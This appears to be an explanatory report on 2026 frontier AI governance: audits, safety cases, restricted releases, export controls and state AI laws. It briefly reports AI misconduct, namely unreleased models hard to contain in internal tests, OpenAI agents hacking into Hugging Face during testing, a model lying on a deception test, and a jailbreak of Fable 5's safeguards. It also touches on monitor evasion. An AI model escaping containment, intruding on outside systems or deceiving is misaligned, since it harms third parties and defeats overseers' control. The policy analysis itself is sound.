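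Reviewers could check the logic and the cited sources. For example, DeepMind had assumed that an AI would need to be as stealthy as a highly skilled human to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. The reviewers pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers even though nobody had hidden anything.

Outsiders can find flaws in a published safety case, but they need access to the company to learn whether those flaws matter. Outside readers of DeepMind's safety case could not check how its argument applied to the company's actual operations. They did not know whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, what tools the model could use, or who oversaw it. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it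 purely as research.

### A proposal for auditing frontier AI

Such access is central to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. An auditor would examine the whole company, including its internal deployment, security and decision-making, because a model that passes every test can still be dangerous if a thief can copy its weights or managers ignore warnings.

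The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its word | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
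| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review relied on Anthropic's own account, so it was closer to level 1. Staff who work inside the company could reach level 2 if they can choose what to examine, but neither arrangement rules out deception.

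Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, because a new model or different safeguards can make an audit out of date within days. To protect auditors' independence, they propose that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. They also suggest a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of American public companies. Several members of the group work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, so they have an interest in demand for it. Their diagnosis may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason for somebody else to write the standards.

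*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

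The last objection is the most serious. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. An accountant cannot close a company either, but a bad audit has consequences because the law requires public companies to publish audited accounts. METR's findings have no such legal backing. They can still embarrass Anthropic, and METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic's evidence, so Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as an apparent attempt to evade oversight.

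Access is not enough by itself. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### Secrecy for security and for convenience

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, such as prompts about weapons or details of their defences. But security does not justify hiding the conclusion, or hiding the evidence from everyone, since companies can still show the evidence to a trusted evaluator, like the confidential panel proposed for NeurIPS.

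Other cases are mixed, including Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and useful to other laboratories. Both could be true, since a method for speeding up research is valuable to Anthropic and would also help a careless rival. Outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason was decisive.

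Some differences between the public and private versions of the August report are harder to explain by security. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That admission of doubt would not help a rival build anything, but it mattered to the public because a factor of 2 was the threshold in Anthropic's own policy.

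Publishing the examples of weak monitoring in full might teach a person or a model how to avoid being caught. But Anthropic could have written that it was withholding examples that should lower readers' confidence in its monitoring, which would have revealed very little.

METR's newer terms similarly let it say whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether its findings depend significantly on what is missing. In its assessment of the acceleration, METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. These disclosures show readers where they still have to trust METR's judgement.

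## The restricted releases of 2026 and what makes a choice voluntary

In 2026 the US government began to take part in deciding who could use the most capable models. Between April and June, Anthropic, OpenAI and the government made four important decisions about access, all prompted by AI's growing ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Only one decision legally compelled a company to restrict a model, but the companies may not have made the others freely.

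### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws largely by itself, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers.

Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited use to cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

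Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic's most conspicuous act of restraint therefore fell outside the policy it had written to govern such decisions. A company can respond faster if it does not wait for its policy to cover a new danger. But without a written rule, outsiders could not tell what would justify a wider release, or whether Anthropic would treat the next such model the same way.

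Despite the restriction, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

Anthropic also soon lost sole control over who was admitted. At the end of April, the White House opposed its plan to add about 70 organisations to the first 50 or so. Officials worried about misuse and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's own use of the model. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, it admitted about 150 more organisations, as announced in its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

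### The executive order of 2 June

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with three parts. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", meaning one with sufficiently advanced cyber abilities. The developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It could also work with the government to choose those partners.

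The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers might therefore not know in advance whether a model would be covered. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a company to tune its model to them, but also harder to show that officials have applied them unfairly.

Section 3(c) of the order prohibits using the scheme to create mandatory licensing or approval before release. This gives developers limited protection because it restricts only that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

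### The order to cut off Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Its classifiers blocked dangerous cyber requests and, as a safety margin, many that were probably harmless.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

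The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a specific behaviour rather than a wide range of dangerous abilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described a much more serious problem and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts.

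Anthropic later published a fuller defence, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reported that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep that ability from attackers. A successful bypass could still be a sign that more serious ones were possible, which might have justified a quick investigation. But it is a weak reason for cutting off every user, and the government did not publish evidence of anything worse.

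Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument for judging jailbreaks by severity instead of treating every one as disqualifying. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. No shared scale existed when the government had to decide.

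Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to rule out their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. That is consistent with punishment, but also with the simpler explanation that officials had a report about only one model.

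### Was using Fable 5 an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export controls. It can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence, and it has done so fairly regularly for computer chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

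The main legal doubt is whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that regulators had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to technology did not count as releasing it.

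The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on large numbers of its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing, because export rules do not treat handing over a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the code. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks, and called the legal authority plausible. But he doubted that this would justify banning all foreign access unless Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. (Lawfare, which published his article, now lists him as a member of Anthropic's staff.)

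One provision cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the order a week later.

The department restored access in steps. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and computing power for research.

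### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, but gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested the limited preview after seeing the company's plans and the model's abilities.

OpenAI's safety framework did not require the preview. In the company's tests, Sol found flaws in web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI judged the model to be below the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI still favoured a phased release because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. But it objected to the government's role in choosing users, saying this should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

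*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested customers and the government gave feedback on them. The scheme from the June executive order did not exist yet. Quartz (2026) described the result as a government-curated list that went beyond that scheme. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department signed off.

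| | Who decided | Evidence | Written rule | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its own tests and outside testing | None required it | Nobody; only Anthropic could reconsider |
| Executive order | President Trump | No particular model cited | The order, with a classified threshold still to come | The order gives nobody a right to sue |
| Fable 5 order | Commerce Department | Amazon's report | Export rules, disputed in this use | Those affected could go to court |
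| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI's briefing and tests | None required it | No published process |

None of these decisions applied a public standard for how dangerous a model must be before its maker restricts it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government resorts to emergency controls and private pressure because there is no standard process. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, argued that since Mythos the country had had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

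Both companies wanted a more predictable process, so any objection they had to an arbitrary order was not necessarily an objection to regulation. Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, and OpenAI wanted a repeatable one.

### What makes a choice voluntary

A company's choice is voluntary if it could have chosen differently without the state punishing it, and it knew this. The definition concerns the company's alternatives rather than its motives. Under it, a choice can be more or less voluntary, because a company may think punishment unlikely without ruling it out.

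By this definition, Anthropic's original decision to restrict Mythos Preview was voluntary. The government had not ordered the restriction, and Anthropic's own policy did not require it. Even if the policy had required it, the decision would have been voluntary, because a company can change its own rules. Without such a requirement, though, outsiders can rely less on Anthropic to make the same decision again. It is less clear whether Glasswing's later size was a voluntary choice, because Anthropic had to take into account the White House's opposition to its first expansion plan.

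Shutting down Fable 5 was not voluntary, even though the order covered only foreigners and Anthropic chose to cut off Americans too. Its only other options were to disobey or to guess its customers' nationality. Some of the promises it made before the model returned were not entirely voluntary either. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attached conditions, which Anthropic accepted. Anthropic might have promised some of this anyway, since it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, but it was in a poor position to refuse while its best model was offline.

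OpenAI's preview is the hardest case. OpenAI presented it as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened the company. But Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI announced the preview, and if Sacks's account is correct, the government had issued the order after Anthropic refused a request.

A request can work like an order even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that a limited preview would cost a company $50 million in delayed sales and an export order would cost it $500 million. A company that cares only about money would refuse the preview if it saw no risk of such an order, but would agree if it thought refusing carried more than a 10% chance of one.

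OpenAI called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected that refusing would lead to a longer delay or a dispute. It may also have wanted to help shape the permanent scheme, and waiting 13 days did it relatively little harm. The preview was probably not fully voluntary, but how voluntary it was depends on private conversations that neither side has published.

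The June scheme could put similar pressure on companies without another export order. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the scheme has no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. Withholding a benefit is different from imposing a punishment, but the difference shrinks if the government is a large customer or if a company needs the benefit to compete.

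A voluntary choice can also be good for business. Restricting Mythos Preview meant giving up sales to the public, but it also gave Anthropic close relationships with large companies that would later pay for access. If Anthropic had been short of computing power, as officials suspected and it denied, serving fewer customers would have cost it little. None of this made the decision less voluntary, though it makes the decision weaker evidence of sacrifice. (Whether the warning itself served as advertising is a separate question.)

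Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 had a similar mixture of possible motives. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company secretly made the model less useful for AI research and reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Such limits might slow dangerous research, but they could also hold back Anthropic's competitors. The company imposed and withdrew them without a government order. Customers had less freedom, because they could not object to limits they did not know about or choose another model in response.

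### Who gains from restricted access

The organisations in Project Glasswing could look for flaws in their systems before attackers had a comparable model, while a bank outside the programme had to wait. Some of the protection spread further, because a partner's repair to a widely used open-source program makes everyone who installs the update safer. Repairs to a partner's own payment system benefit only the company and its customers.

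Selected companies can also gain an advantage over competitors. Anthropic reduced this problem by limiting Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, so a bank could use it to check its software but not to design new products. OpenAI announced no such limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for nearly two weeks the chosen companies could use a better general-purpose model than their rivals could. Such a short advantage may not matter much, but it would if early access became routine. Ropes & Gray warned that the June order could create a tier of companies with preferential access to the most capable models.

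How companies were chosen was largely hidden. By June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic declined to name the new ones, which were in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Withholding the names has a security rationale, because attackers could use a published list to decide whose accounts to steal. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the selection favoured Anthropic's customers and investors over more vulnerable organisations.

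The June executive order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations are the most likely to be left out if companies choose only large partners. Access alone may not help them much, because a small hospital also needs staff who can act on what a model finds.

In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives said they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned that laboratories might game any benchmarks the rules relied on. In October, Anthropic let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. The company still sets the criteria, but applicants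 no longer have to be on a list of invited partners.

Foreign users had the least protection from a sudden American decision. The June cut-off hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. According to a commentary in Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as offering frontier ability "without the risk of export controls", while the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models. If restrictions drive legitimate users to models with weaker safeguards, they may reduce misuse of one model but make the overall risk harder to control.

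### Later models in 2026

Restricted release soon became a regular way of selling frontier models. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted organisations, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The new versions addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

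OpenAI took a similar approach with its next model, Astra. In August it slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. It planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The restriction on Astra, unlike the one on Mythos Preview, followed a finding that the model had crossed a named threshold.

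Selling two versions of one model lets the public use most of its abilities without giving everyone the most dangerous ones. This approach depends on the safeguards in the public version, because a user who bypasses them reaches the same underlying model.

### Models kept for internal use

Some models are not released even to trusted partners. In August Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that appeared to be more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Its staff used both models "heavily" for programming, agentic tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains in ordinary research. The company was less confident than before in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

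Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

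The report is hard to dismiss because it has many sources, but the sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot test the models. The companies did not deny the concern in the replies Mills published. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

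Most of the arrangements described so far, such as system cards and the White House promise to report on new models, apply only when a company prepares a release. The 30-day window in the June executive order likewise applies only when a company plans to give the model to trusted partners. A company that never plans to release a model may therefore never trigger these checks.

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February, six weeks before the public learned of the model from its system card. It had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, its first review of this kind. The review was a sensible start on a norm for internal use, but one day is a short time to look for rare faults, and Anthropic both conducted the review and decided whether the model had passed.

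Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) recounts that OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face during testing, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible. Withholding a model from release does not prevent this kind of harm if the model can reach computers outside the company.

A norm that judges companies only by what they release can reward the wrong behaviour. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself looks cautious, but it may be using that model to build an even stronger one. Its competitors cannot buy the same help, so the developer alone gets the advantage that selected partners would have under a restricted release. The company can still earn money and prestige from the model's work. Anthropic, for example, used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis,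 one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Some rules do apply before release, such as California's requirement to report on internal use. The Commerce Department's June order also applied inside Anthropic, barring the company's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But an employee's nationality has little to do with whether a model might escape its test environment, and Rozenshtein noted that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A rule designed for internal use would instead take effect when staff or AI agents first get access to a model, and would cover what the model can reach and who monitors it.

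## Whether self-regulation delayed the law or prepared it

Anthropic published the first safety framework more than two years before California made such frameworks compulsory. The companies' own rules may have delayed the law by weakening demand for it, or lawmakers may have needed those rules as a model before they could write a workable law.

### How companies can keep a law away

The argument that self-regulation delays law has four premises:

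1. Passing a law costs its supporters time, money and political effort.
2. They will make that effort only if the law would achieve much more than companies already do voluntarily.
3. Companies can narrow the gap by regulating themselves.
4. Doing so costs them less than obeying the law would.

If all four hold, companies will regulate themselves just enough that campaigning for the law is not worth the trouble. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this idea, in which companies deter citizens from entering politics much as a firm might deter a rival from entering its market.

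A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a safety law would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, a successful campaign leaves the public 70 better off. If companies voluntarily provide safety worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is no more than the campaign would cost. If campaigning costs 60, companies need to provide only 40 to make the campaign not worthwhile. Companies therefore do more when the threat of a law is greater. Maxwell and colleagues found this pattern in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where growing membership of conservation groups made regulation more likely.

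In the example, the public ends up with 70 either way. Lyon argued in "Green Firms Bearing Gifts" (*Regulation*, 2003) that this kind of self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public, because campaigners can still press for a law if it disappoints them. But they have to know what companies are providing. If voluntary measures appear to be worth 70 but are worth only 40, nobody campaigns and the public loses 30. This is a bigger problem for frontier AI than for chemicals, because outsiders can't measure how much risk a developer has removed. A company can also drop a promise after the campaign for a law has faded, and campaigners must then pay to start again.

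### How companies can make a law possible

The opposing argument is that self-regulation prepared the law by helping to show lawmakers which safety duties were workable. Lawmakers cannot easily judge this themselves when the technology changes every few months, but companies find out by trying, and publish some of the results. Once one company has adopted a measure, its rivals can hardly call it impossible, and the company has a reason to want a law that makes them adopt it too.

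Lyon's example is DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later, governments tightened an international treaty to phase them out completely by 2000, and many observers credited DuPont with prompting the change. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes, so it gained more than anyone from the tighter rule.

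Lyon distinguishes industries that act together, usually to prevent regulation, from individual companies that may want it. AI companies have made joint pledges at the White House, but they have also acted individually. In 2025, Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law. CSIS describes the proposal as explicitly intended to inform legislators.

### What lawmakers copied and added

The texts of the laws strongly support the second argument. California's SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security of model weights and risks from internal use. The amended RAISE Act, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat the list almost word for word. All three also let a developer meet its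 duty to report on a new model by putting the required information in the model's system card.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code is also built around frameworks, but sets stricter requirements for what they contain.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
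|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the company's approach to ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics, from 2028 | "State-of-the-art", with measurable risk tiers |
| Changes to it | Published with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Logged with reasons; regulator sees the full text within five business days |
| Serious incidents | Reported within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Deadline depends on severity |
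| Outside checks | Company says how far outsiders were involved | Same | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators get access, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Approval before release | None | None | None | None |

SB 53's most important addition is that large developers must follow their own frameworks or risk a fine. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the Midas Project, describes how xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, saying the limit did not apply to coding models. Had SB 53 been in force, California's attorney general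 could have asked a court to decide whether that excuse was good enough.

The state laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois protect safety staff who report dangers. But all three states define a reportable incident narrowly, counting the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury.

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It sees the unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may redact it, and the state is entitled only to the redacted version.

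The EU Code also limits companies' control over outsiders' findings. Signatories must give independent evaluators access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the results by more than 30 business days. Anthropic, by contrast, could have blocked METR's October 2026 review altogether.

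None of these texts requires government approval before a model is released. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement only identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts.

The three states also left out the last step of a complete safety framework, the conditions for halting. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but no state requires it to stop if they are inadequate. The EU Code comes closer, because signatories commit to basing release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves.

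### What companies lobbied for

Companies largely resisted bills that went beyond their own practice and accepted bills that did not, as one would expect if they were using self-regulation to avoid binding rules.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that supplied computing power. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, opposing it and arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators had made many of them, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass it.

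Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He objected to the bill's design, so the veto is weak evidence that he thought voluntary rules were enough. He then commissioned the expert report that shaped SB 53, a bill that a California Assembly analysis called "much narrower than its predecessor".

According to a California Legislature analysis, the sponsors of SB 53 were three advocacy groups rather than companies: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Developers were divided over the bill. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, describe Anthropic as an early proponent that would have preferred a consistent federal approach. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with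 a federal agency. That request fits the first argument closely, because it would have let companies replace a legal duty in California with a voluntary promise made elsewhere.

Audits met more resistance than frameworks did. California legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was removed during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. The final act also dropped whistleblower protection and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

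The audit requirement survived in Illinois. The Springfield Business Journal reported that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless supported the bill. Neither was then subject to a compulsory annual audit, so their support is evidence against the idea that companies accept only rules that require what they already do. Their support may still have been partly self-interested. Both companies were used to outside testing, and the law would impose the same checks on large rivals such as Meta and xAI. Like DuPont, they could favour a rule that would cost them less than it cost their competitors.

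Companies also divided over Europe's rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. According to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Act still applies to Meta, and any company that does not sign must show that it complies by other means.

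### Federal limits on state law

The argument that self-regulation delayed the law is most convincing in Washington. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state rules on frontier models. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that year but dropped it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had publicly opposed the ban and called for a federal transparency standard instead.

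The Trump administration kept trying to block state AI laws. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and that in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law to override them. Gallagher notes that those recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the administration relied on voluntary arrangements such as the testing scheme in its June executive order.

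Lyon saw a similar pattern in American climate policy. When industry defeated President Clinton's proposed energy tax in 1993, the government offered voluntary programmes instead. Lyon argued that such programmes can delay legislation even if they do some good, because companies fight a bill harder when they expect a milder programme if it fails.

Self-regulation did not stop three states from legislating, so the strongest version of the first argument is wrong about the states. In a weaker version, self-regulation limited what they could pass. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed while those resembling industry practice became law. That finding is consistent with the weaker version, but also with the second argument, because lawmakers who rely on companies to show what is workable will mostly require what companies already do. Telling the two apart would require knowing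 what legislators would have passed without frameworks to copy, which might have been something stronger or nothing at all.

### Does the law inherit weak norms?

Even if self-regulation prepared the law, the resulting law may be weak. When a statute requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can reduce its legal duty by rewriting the framework.

All three state laws let a company make a material change to its framework without permission, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. This rule would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard just before it released Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic published the change. The framework must still cover all ten topics, but no state sets a minimum for what a company must promise on any of them.

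New York gives its regulator a little more information, because the framework must explain "in detail" how the company handles each topic and officials can demand further reports. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company kept its promises, which does not help much if the promises are weak.

Companies may also write one set of rules for the law and another for the public. According to Gallagher, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that defined levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them, and kept its more detailed scaling policy voluntary. The prospect of a fine had given the company a reason to keep its most demanding commitments out of the compliance framework. So when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it was changing the voluntary policy.

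Vague wording also causes trouble. That same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had classed as highly capable at hacking. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model, but OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. Nobody had the authority to settle the question before the model went on sale.

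California's fines are also small for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in an average of $1 million about every 16 minutes. Under the AI Act, a company with an annual turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million.

The EU has the best protection against weakened frameworks. A signatory must keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art", justify its risk tiers and assess every year whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. If one company loosened its rules while others kept theirs, officials could compare its framework with the others. If every company loosened its rules, the standard for "state-of-the-art" might fall too. But the AI Act would still require providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of their frameworks.

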